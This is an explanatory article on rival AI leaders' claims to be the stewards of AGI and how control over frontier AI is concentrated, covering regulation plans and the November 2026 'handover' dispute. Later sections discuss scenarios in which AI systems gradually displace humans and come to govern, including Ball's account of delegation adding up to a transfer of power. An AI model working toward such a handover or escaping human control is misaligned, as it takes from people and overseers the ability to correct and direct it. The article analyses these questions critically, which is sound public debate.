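# AI leaders' rival claims to be the steward of AGI, and the concentration of control over its development

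## AGI, its main developers and the kinds of control over it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. A handful of companies say they are trying to build it. Several of their leaders have warned, in some cases for more than a decade, that it could end in catastrophe. *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025) recounts that in 2015 Sam Altman of OpenAI called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

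All three kept building. The usual explanation is that someone will build AGI regardless, so it should be someone careful. A leader who argues this is claiming to be a steward of AGI, someone who holds the technology in trust for humanity and not only for a company's owners or a state. Several leaders make this claim at once, and together they have considerable control over how the most capable AI reaches the world.

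### What the terms mean

AGI has no agreed definition, and many of the proposed definitions come from companies that sell AI systems. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) gives this as one reason agreement is unlikely, since each company tends to define AGI to include whatever its own best model does well.

OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles from 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Researchers at Google DeepMind instead proposed five levels of AGI in 2023. According to METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, the lowest level is "Emerging" AGI, roughly on a par with an unskilled person at non-physical tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) draws on psychology to assess whether a system has the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, such as reasoning,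 working memory and mathematics, out of 10 points each, and a total of 100 means AGI. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, scored 57, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. Developers have released several generations of models since, so the scores are out of date. The definitions still differ enough that a system that did most office work better than people, but forgot everything between sessions, could satisfy OpenAI's definition and could never score above 90 on this one.

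*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies this kind of comparison to the claim that AGI has already arrived because current systems beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, only the one based purely on task performance supported the claim. Three did not, and the economic family could not settle it without evidence of systems actually replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so newer models might well fare differently. Even so, the preprint seems right that whoever sets the working definition also determines when a company can announce that AGI has arrived, and that money and regulation may depend on the timing. An earlier contract between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft is an example. According to The Decoder, citing reporting by The Information, the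 contract counted a system as AGI only once it could generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) places it at the top of a three-step scale, above AGI and narrow AI, which does a single job well. Superintelligence is no easier to measure than AGI. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people. They suggested tracking progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where to set that limit or who would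 check that companies kept to it.

"Super intelligence" has also acquired a second, much looser use. In the autumn of 2026, President Trump ordered the US government to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence" in its public communications, according to Infobae's *SpaceX renombra su división estrella a SpaceXSI tras la nueva directiva* (2026), so on a federal website it may refer to an ordinary chatbot.

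Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which can then do the next round of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and says "We are not there yet." It does describe a partial version. By Anthropic's own count, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In one trial, Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap on an open problem in AI safety, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in roughly a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Recursive self-improvement matters to arguments about stewardship because a developer whose models speed up its own research might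 turn a small lead into a large one.

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. California's SB 53, a law of September 2025, defines the term by the amount of computation used in training. According to a summary by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Unlike the everyday meaning, these legal thresholds stay the same as models improve, unless someone changes them. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, notes that legislators foresaw this and required a state department to review the definitions every year and recommend updates.

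### The companies and their leaders

Six organisations account for most of the claims to stewardship.

| Organisation | Founded | Led by | Where its founders had worked | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, now Google DeepMind | 2010; Google bought it in 2014 | Demis Hassabis | Elixir Studios, a video game company (Hassabis), then academic research | Solve intelligence, then use it to solve other problems |
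| OpenAI | 2015 | Sam Altman | Y Combinator (Altman), Tesla and SpaceX (Elon Musk), Stripe (Brockman), Google (Ilya Sutskever) | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei | OpenAI | Develop advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 2023 | Elon Musk | OpenAI (Musk was a co-founder), Tesla, SpaceX | Understand the universe |
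| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI (Sutskever, Daniel Levy), Apple (Daniel Gross) | Build a safe superintelligence and no other product |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Alexandr Wang | Scale AI, a data-labelling company (Wang) | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone |

Half of these developers trace back to OpenAI. Amodei and his co-founders left it to start Anthropic. Musk helped to found it, later fell out with it, and set up xAI as a competitor. Sutskever, its chief scientist, took part in what Fortune (2024) called a failed mutiny against Altman in November 2023, and announced Safe Superintelligence the following June. OpenAI's own founders started it because they worried that Google, through DeepMind, would reach AGI first. A venture capitalist writing in Brookings' *Researchers United?* sees this as an old Silicon Valley habit and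 compares it to the eight engineers who quit Shockley Semiconductor in 1957 to start Fairchild. Some of those who left OpenAI gave a less usual reason: they wanted to build AI with different values about safety.

xAI needs a note on names. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired it in February 2026, in a merger that valued the combined business at $1.25 trillion according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It became SpaceXAI that July, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported, and in October Musk announced a third name, SpaceXSI, to match the government's new vocabulary.

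Safe Superintelligence describes itself as a laboratory "with one goal and one product". Unlike the other main developers, it had released no product by August 2026, although it had raised $7 billion according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether it is a frontier developer, and it presumably falls short of California's revenue test for a large frontier developer.

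### Five kinds of control

Concentration of control is the degree to which a few people or institutions decide how developers build and release advanced AI and how others may use it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes the process as AI capabilities coming under the control of fewer actors. However, people often conflate at least five different kinds of control.

**Inputs.** Training a frontier model takes chips, money and skilled staff, and anyone who can grant or withhold them has some control over who competes. Safe Superintelligence had $7 billion but still needed hardware to build a model. In July 2026 it got access to Vera Rubin, the newest platform from the chip designer Nvidia (SiliconANGLE, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*, 2026). Staff may be the scarcest input. An experienced technologist cited in the Brookings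 commentary guessed that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The commentary adds that the number has since grown, but this scarcity helps to explain pay packages of $5 million a year or more.

**The rules a model follows.** Developers train their models to refuse some requests, to put some people's instructions ahead of others' and to handle contested subjects in particular ways. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol a small child can safely take. She may get a number, a warning or a refusal, depending partly on choices that a few employees made months earlier. Those choices affect everyone who uses the model, and most users never see them.

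A company can control who has access to a finished model. In 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too powerful for public release, Tom's Hardware reported. Only organisations that Anthropic had picked could use it, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic says the model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software in the first weeks.

**The company itself.** Boards can dismiss chief executives, and shareholders can usually vote on who sits on the board. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The board had the formal power, but it lost to employees whose labor OpenAI could not replace. Voting rights differ a lot between these companies and can change when one of them sells shares to the public. Anthropic did so in November 2026, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI #195*.

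**Government.** A state can overrule all of the above. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest frontier models. The department cited national security concerns but did not define them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A researcher in Toronto who had been using one of those models would have lost access even though Anthropic, its board and its investors had not chosen to remove it.

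Spreading one kind of control does not necessarily spread the others. Zuckerberg said in early 2025 that the best way to keep AI from getting out of hand was to make it "pretty equally distributed", and Pillay reports that he pointed to open-source models as the way to do this. When a company releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, it gives up control over access to that model. It also gives up much of its control over the rules the model follows, because a skilled user can retrain the model to ignore them. But the company keeps its data centres and researchers, and the same people still decide whether the next model will be open.

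### The stewardship argument

Leaders put the case for their own leadership in many ways, but the reasoning usually comes down to four steps:

1. AGI is coming whether or not we build it.
2. Whoever leads in building it will shape how it turns out.
3. We are more careful than our rivals.
4. So we should lead.

OpenAI's charter has an early version of the argument from the second step to the fourth. It states that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Safe Superintelligence combines the third and fourth steps in its plan to advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety stays ahead.

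The less careful rival in the third step can be a state or another company. Amodei has said that building too fast risks humanity losing control, and that if his side builds too slowly "then the authoritarian countries could win". OpenAI's charter deals with rival companies, and it allows that one of them might be the careful party. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years.

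Several kinds of evidence bear on a leader's claim to be the steward of AGI, and each has different uses. Public statements establish what a leader has promised and when, though Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Pillay that the idealism in them often does not match the business logic behind decisions. Private records can expose such a mismatch. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* recalls that they did so for a large fossil fuel producer, whose public statements contradicted its internal climate projections. But when records come out through a lawsuit, each side's lawyers choose what to put forward. Audits compare conduct with promises, so they work only when the promises are specific enough to check. Surveys measure whether people trust a company, not whether it deserves trust. A formal model can show whether "the careful should lead" follows from stated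 assumptions about a race, but it has to assume which racer is careful.

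## What the rival leaders say in public about who should guard AGI

The leaders of the main AI companies have different fears. Amodei mostly warns about careless developers and authoritarian states, and Altman about a few companies ending up with all the power. Hassabis worries about haste. Musk set out to stop Google, and later OpenAI, from winning, and Zuckerberg objects to superintelligence that a central authority directs on everyone's behalf. Each man usually proposes a safeguard close to what his own company already does. That is a reason to look closely at how he argues from the danger to his company's approach, though it doesn't prove bad faith. Someone who feared careless developers might well start a company that emphasizes care.

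### Amodei: a careful company at the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why he thought it made sense to found Anthropic. He argues that the odds of AI causing a disaster aren't fixed, but depend on which safeguards developers put in place, how well they can see what a model is doing internally, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore thinks a careful developer can make its own models safer, and can also make everyone else's safer through what he calls a "Race to the Top".

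His main example is hiring. When engineers turn down a competitor's offer and join Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the competitor why. After a few have done this, he says, the other company almost always becomes much more interested in the practice. He describes a similar effect with customers and sometimes with the press. Other companies can also copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

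Amodei bases his argument for leading on the same mechanism. He says a company in second place can still push others to raise their standards, but the leader has more influence. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He nevertheless considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are large, and developers can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed this could be done safely.

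The hiring story is plausible and more concrete than most of what the other leaders offer, but it probably works best for practices that recruits can see and like. It would do less for an expensive precaution that few candidates ask about, such as holding a finished model back for three months. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects more fundamentally that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to run its race to the top, so it encourages competitors to do both. This is a bad trade if the "top" is still not safe enough. Amodei's concession about second place also weakens his case for being first. His argument supports having a careful company near the frontier more clearly than having one in the lead.

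Amodei has also said he dislikes his position. In a CNN interview in September 2026, he was uneasy that so few private companies control frontier development, and said the technology "belongs to all of us", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. The interviewer had asked him about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and noted that Coxon had praised Anthropic as the most responsible company in the industry.

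### Altman: AI in as many hands as possible

Altman starts from a different danger, that a handful of companies could control superintelligence. In *Our principles*, published on 26 April, Altman (2026) contrasts that future with one in which people hold power "in a decentralized way". He prefers the second, and says OpenAI's goal is to get truly general AI to as many people as possible. His first principle, democratization, also requires that democratic processes, not the laboratories alone, settle the key decisions about AI. In the same month he spoke of a "ring of power" dynamic around AGI, a reference to the ring in Tolkien's novels that corrupts whoever holds it.

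Wide access can coexist with centralized control. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman's alternative to concentration is users equipped with AGI rather than a field of competing providers, and OpenAI can remain a central provider. If one company served every adult in the world the same model at the same price, access would be equal, but the company could still change what the model refuses to do for all of them overnight. Altman's commitment to democratic decisions would deal with this problem, but the principles do not specify which process would decide or what OpenAI would do if the decision went against it. They do state that OpenAI may at times have to trade some of its users' empowerment for more resilience.

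Altman's complaint about rivals became sharper in August 2026, when he told the podcaster David Senra that some people were so nervous about the size of the risks that they felt a need to protect the world, and would give up a lot of liberty for safety. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, thinks Altman was almost certainly referring to Amodei, though he did not name him. If Wheatley is right, the two men disagree about what a company's fear of AI implies. Amodei treats it as a reason to trust the company with more responsibility, while Altman thinks it could lead the company to take control away from everyone else.

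Both worries seem reasonable, and a company could fail in both ways. Neither company has given up much control of its models. Wheatley notes that OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025 but keeps its most powerful ones closed, and Anthropic had released none.

The best theoretical support for Altman's position comes from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Ball ranks concentration of power as the largest and most serious long-run AI risk, though he stresses that he writes for himself and not for the company. He argues that rulers have always needed the cooperation of a great many people, who served as soldiers and officials and paid the taxes. If machines can do the fighting and the paperwork, and data centres can supply the revenue, a government may no longer need that cooperation. Ball is writing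 mainly about states, but someone would have to supply the machines, so his argument also gives the public a reason to watch companies like OpenAI.

Altman made perhaps his plainest claim to stewardship at Dreamforce 2026, a conference run by the software company Salesforce. He said the world was right to fear that some AI companies could get too much power. He then asked the world to trust OpenAI to do what is right, and said the company understood how much was at stake (TechRadar, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ‘the world is right to be afraid’*, 2026). He gave no argument for that trust, and any of his competitors could make the same request.

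### An advertising campaign about trust

The two companies' dispute over trustworthiness has extended to advertising. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. Anthropic responded in February with a Super Bowl campaign in which an actor playing an AI adviser interrupts personal advice to promote a product. The campaign's message was that ads were coming to AI but not to Claude. Altman replied on X that the commercials were funny but dishonest, because OpenAI would never run ads the way they showed. He also accused Anthropic of wanting to control what people do with AI, a complaint he made in more general terms to Senra six months later.

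OpenAI was bringing in ads, as Anthropic's commercials said, but it had said it would label them and keep them separate from the answers, so the commercials mocked a format it had ruled out. Anthropic was also asking viewers to choose between companies on trust while giving them little to check. Its promise to carry no ads is at least easy to verify, since any user would notice if Anthropic broke it, but it has little bearing on whether Anthropic would be careful with a much more powerful model.

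### Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg

Hassabis presents himself as a careful scientist in a field where others are moving too fast. In an interview with Time in January 2023, he advised against moving fast and breaking things, and compared some people working on AI to experimentalists who do not realise they are holding dangerous material. In 2025 he proposed an international research centre for AGI modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, together with an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Of the five leaders' proposals, his would take the most control away from the proposer's own company. But it depends on governments agreeing to create these institutions, and Google DeepMind keeps competing in the meantime.

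Musk helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. In April 2023 he told Fox News that he would create a third option because he no longer trusted either company. He complained that others were training AI to be politically correct, which he considered training it to lie. He said his own system would seek the truth and try to understand the universe, and he thought it would be unlikely to wipe out humans because they are an interesting part of the universe.

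By Musk's own account, the first counterweight became part of the danger, and he has given no particular reason why the second should turn out differently. Also, a superintelligence that finds people interesting might keep them alive without leaving them in charge of anything. Musk seems to accept this. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he recently repeated his old view that humans will become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives, although he also backs linking brains to computers so that people can keep some advantage.

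Zuckerberg's case is closest to Altman's. In a letter of July 2025, he wrote that Meta wanted to give everyone a personal superintelligence to pursue their own aims. He contrasted this with companies that would direct superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work, leaving people to live on a share of the output. Meta had a better claim than OpenAI to be spreading control, because it had released its leading models with open weights. But Zuckerberg also warned in the letter that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. This was a significant qualification from someone who had called for AI to be evenly distributed only months earlier, and it left Meta to decide what to release.

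### Three plans for regulation

By July 2026 three of the five had put forward plans that would give outsiders some power over their companies. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a memo within a period of five weeks. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, finds that they agree on a good deal:

- Independent outsiders should test frontier models before release, whereas companies have mostly reported on themselves.
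- A single body should set standards, certify that companies meet them and restrict access to models that it judges too dangerous.
- The United States should lead, so that developers do not face a patchwork of state laws or rival national rules.
- The rules should cover only the small class of the most powerful models. All three memos justify this with near-term threats to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

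They disagree about how much power Washington should have. Amodei wants a federal agency that could block a release outright, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration has to approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. The difference would matter most when a company and its testers disagreed. Suppose testers find that a new model gives real help to someone trying to make a dangerous virus, and the developer insists that its safeguards are good enough. Under Amodei's plan, a federal official could stop the release. If the standards body were independent of government, whether it could do the same would depend on how much authority the law gave it, and its decision would depend on who appointed its members.

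Three competitors have asked to be regulated, which is some evidence that they are sincere. Critics have another explanation, that established companies like rules newcomers cannot afford to follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that his advocacy has brought accusations of "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. The plans' narrow scope weakens the simplest version of this charge, because the rules would not apply to a start-up building an ordinary app. But a new company that wanted to train a frontier model would have to pass tests that the existing leaders had helped to design.

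It is also unclear how firmly Altman held to his plan. Wheatley reports that in August, about a month after the memos, Altman disagreed with Amodei's push for more government regulation because he thought it would trade liberty for safety. The two positions are compatible if he objects only to a strong federal veto, but he did little to publicize how much he and Amodei agreed on.

By the end of November they had moved closer on the pace of development. Amodei's second essay on pacing outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Altman and Brockman then proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives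 up human control, and asked other developers to commit to the same. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards.

This admission is awkward for OpenAI because the stewardship argument assumes that a careful company can take the lead and keep it. If caution makes a company lose its lead, the most careful developer will tend to fall behind unless something also slows the others. OpenAI's reasoning is a good argument for binding rules but a weaker one for relying on any one company's character, including OpenAI's.

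### The "handover" dispute of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the leaders began to argue about whether people should stay in charge at all once AI is much more capable than they are. Participants called the alternative a "handover", a word they often used for two separate things.

Delegating tasks to AI is different from giving it the authority to govern. When people delegate a task, even a very large one, they keep the power to check or reverse the AI's work, or to take the task back. An AI with the authority to govern makes binding decisions about how society runs, and people cannot overrule it. A hospital that lets an AI system set drug doses because it makes fewer mistakes than the doctors has delegated a task. If a system decided how much the whole country spent on hospitals, and voters had no way to remove it, it would be governing.

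Ball set off much of the argument with a lecture at Harvard on 22 October, which he adapted into an essay, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*. He again wrote in his own name, not the company's. The "silent consensus" is his term for an assumption he finds throughout the AI industry, that machines will replace humans as the main force in society. He told the audience that people in the industry accept this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

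His essay describes how it could happen without anyone choosing it. A company's AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and run the factories better than competitors whose human staff use AI as a tool. Human managers only slow the company down, so its owners have a strong incentive to step back, and competitors have to do the same or lose. If this goes on throughout the world economy, delegations that each make commercial sense may eventually add up to something that looks a lot like a transfer of power, with markets serving the demands of machines at least as much as those of people.

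Ball rejects this outcome and also doubts that it is close. He pointed out that people who held the consensus view five or ten years ago would probably have expected AI this capable to cause far more unemployment. But he conceded that if autonomous companies started to beat human ones, many basic tenets of liberalism might have to be abandoned. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* criticises his remedies, which by its account include confining knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. It argues that these remedies would leave a few companies, presumably including OpenAI, with a monopoly. This is a hostile reading, but the tension is real for someone who considers concentrated power the greatest long-run risk, because stopping everyone from building a certain kind of AI probably takes a powerful enforcer.

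Altman joined in at the start of November, writing on X that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence, and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress". The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that he also opposed a future in which humans do whatever tasks AI systems consider worthy of reward. This closely resembles a passage in a 2024 essay by Amodei, who suggested one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans". Altman did not name Amodei in the remarks that The Tribune quotes, but the similar wording seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

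Mills reported in Axios on 25 November that leading AI executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees had reached a consensus that humans will, and in many cases should, hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. She also mentioned an old Anthropic slide, made public in litigation, that included the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box".

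Several of her sources spoke on the record. Alexandr Wang of Meta had written on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Ball told her that the view Wang was attacking is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, and that some of them think it is a good one. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued publicly for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

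The rest of the case against Amodei came from his own past statements, and it is uneven. Two of the statements do describe delegation to AI. In February 2026 he told the New York Times that people would really want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Axios compares this reasoning to the case for self-driving cars, where fewer deaths would be a good reason for people to drive less. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems might lead research projects and give orders to humans.

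Axios also cited Dario Amodei's remark in February that fully autonomous weapons might one day be needed to defend democracy, but CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* shows that he was explaining why Anthropic would not let the US military use its models for such weapons. He said that current AI was nowhere near reliable enough and that nobody had settled how to oversee an army of drones. The passage about AI systems distributing resources is more damaging, because deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do. But he offered the idea as one possibility among others, and said that the AI systems' judgement could derive from human values.

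Amodei called the accusation absurd in a post the same day, which Zvi reproduces in *Being Against Handoverism*. He compared government by AI to autocracy. Autocrats have always promised faster and better decisions, he wrote, and even if they could deliver them, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination in exchange. He called handing governance to AI a terrible idea and said he would argue for it openly if he believed in it, as he had with other unpopular views.

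He then distinguished governance from automation and called his view of automation "mixed". He favours letting AI drive cars, design drugs and write software from start to finish, because it will save lives and create wealth. But he gave reasons for limits: automating too fast may put many people out of work, people may not be able to trust safety research done by AI, and they may want to keep doing some things themselves. He also repeated that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision.

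The public positions at the end of November were therefore closer together than the headlines suggested.

| | Delegating tasks to AI | Giving AI authority to govern |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Supports it in many areas, including some life-critical ones, with limits on AI building its own successors | Rejects it |
| Altman | Supports it; OpenAI's products exist to do more and more valuable tasks for users | Rejects it |
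| Ball | Supports AI that extends what people can do; fears that competition will push them out of running companies | Rejects it |
| Wang | Did not mention it in the remark Axios quoted | Rejects it |
| Musk | Backs brain–computer technology to help people keep up | Predicts that humans will lose their place, without calling it desirable |

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. He cites an estimate by Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. Her estimate is presumably an impression and not a count, since she had moved to San Francisco three weeks before she published *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026). That essay quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company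 who did not want rule by a benevolent AI but could see no other option once superintelligence existed.

Zvi, who is critical of Anthropic's plan, concludes that the denial is consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public. He also thinks the attribution to "top AI executives" in the Axios report largely signals a claim that OpenAI likes to spread. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has also disavowed the silent consensus. On this evidence, the charge that Amodei himself favours rule by AI looks weak, though it seems fairly likely that some of his employees do.

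The more important disagreement is about whether people can keep delegating tasks to AI without eventually letting it govern. Ball's example suggests that they may not be able to, because they could hand over one task after another, each for a good reason, until they no longer understood enough to take anything back. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" similarly said of the AI industry that opposing a handoff is easy in principle, but the organisations that hand more of themselves over to AI have been the ones that succeed. Zvi complains that none of the companies has a stable plan for avoiding this, apart from not building superintelligence.

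Altman has accepted part of the problem. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, he said that preventing a gradual handover means dealing with competitive pressure and with both accidental and deliberate transfers of control. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, gives human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But it also says that competition between companies drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. In Ball's example, competition pushes people out, so OpenAI will need to explain how to keep the benefits of competition without that effect.

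### The decision nobody voted on

In his defence, Amodei said that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the race to build AGI, replied the same day that no public ever voted on whether to build it. A legitimate process for a technology as transformative as Amodei expects would have to start with that question. Instead, the companies have decided to build it, and at most they ask people how they would adjust the result. For example, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project once asked around 1,000 Americans to help revise the written principles that guide Claude, but Anthropic decided what to do with their answers.

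In September 2026 a CBS interviewer asked Amodei whether he would give the technology to the government. He said he would give it to "the right combination of governments", because a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. When she asked whether he was really willing to hand over Anthropic, he said he did not know about handing it over, but he could imagine some kind of oversight or joint governance by democratically elected governments, which would take years to set up.

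Joint governance would address the worry about any one steward better than anything else Amodei has proposed, but the timing is a problem. Obsolete points out that he has also written that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2027. If both estimates are right, the technology would arrive well before the governments were ready to share control of it, and Anthropic or a competitor would control it in the meantime. In February, Amodei had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's principles, but that he would not do this now because legislatures are so slow.

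The objection has some weaknesses. Electorates almost never vote on whether to develop a technology, and there was no referendum on the internet. Elected governments could ban or license AGI research, but mostly they have not. Obsolete also says confidently that no public would choose to build a machine that replaces its own labor, which is plausible but which no country has tested. Amodei would presumably add that a vote binds only the country that holds it, and that authoritarian states would keep developing AGI.

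But the comparison with the internet is limited, because the internet's inventors did not say that it might kill everyone. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have signed a statement that AI carries a risk of extinction, and people who accept that risk on behalf of others owe them a better justification than people who build an ordinary product. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, challenges their usual justification, arguing that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable because regulation shapes what companies find profitable to build. He grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still sees no reason to let the industry police itself. At the time, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

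## Studies of the language leaders use about AGI

Barkett (2026) shares Karpf's view that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. *The Compulsory Imaginary*, the closest academic reading of how these leaders write, compares two essays published within weeks of each other in autumn 2024. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* is about 1,000 words long and confident in tone, while Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is roughly ten times as long and full of qualifications. Barkett argues that both essays make the same four rhetorical moves, and that the two companies' position pushes their leaders to make them.

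His main concept is the "sociotechnical imaginary", a term from Jasanoff and Kim, two scholars of science and society. It means a picture of a good future that a technology will supposedly bring about. Powerful institutions promote this picture in public until many people take it for granted, and it usually includes an answer to who should be in charge. One of Barkett's examples is Atoms for Peace, the programme through which the US government promoted nuclear power. Americans who disliked the government's nuclear plans could at least vote against it. He argues that OpenAI and Anthropic now promote a future in much the same way, but answer to investors and not to voters.

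A company that persuades people AGI is close will find it easier to raise money and hire researchers, which may in turn bring AGI closer. Leaders' essays about AGI are therefore worth studying even when they announce no product and report no experiment.

### Four moves in two essays

Amodei wrote that he is often turned off by AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then described a world in which AI has defeated most diseases and doubled the human lifespan. Barkett thinks the disclaimer makes the predictions more persuasive, because a writer who has seen through the hype seems trustworthy. His example from Altman is the admission that AI "will not be an entirely positive story". It fits poorly, because Altman was conceding that AI has downsides, not that he might sound like a prophet. Elsewhere in his essay, Altman predicted without such a disclaimer that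 superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*).

**Presenting AGI as inevitable.** Altman listed the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, and said the path to the next age is "paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett points out that a path exists before anyone walks along it, so the wording hides the fact that particular companies and investors chose to build this technology. He also quotes Amodei's phrase "this is where humanity was already headed". But Amodei was writing about democracy and the rule of law, and had just called the trend at least a statistical tendency, though perhaps not inevitable. Barkett does not use a better example from near the start of the essay, where Amodei says that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable (unless the risks derail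 everything)" because market forces drive it. This is almost exactly the first step of the stewardship argument.

**Conceding risk inside an optimistic frame.** On the loss of jobs, Altman wrote, "I have no fear that we'll run out of things to do". He added that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter, which makes anyone who worries about work seem short-sighted. Barkett overstates his case when he says that Altman made only one concession to risk. heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* reports that Altman also warned that wars could break out and AI could become a tool for the rich if computing power stays scarce. But in Altman's account these dangers come from building too little, so his remedy is more chips and energy, which fits Barkett's reading rather well.

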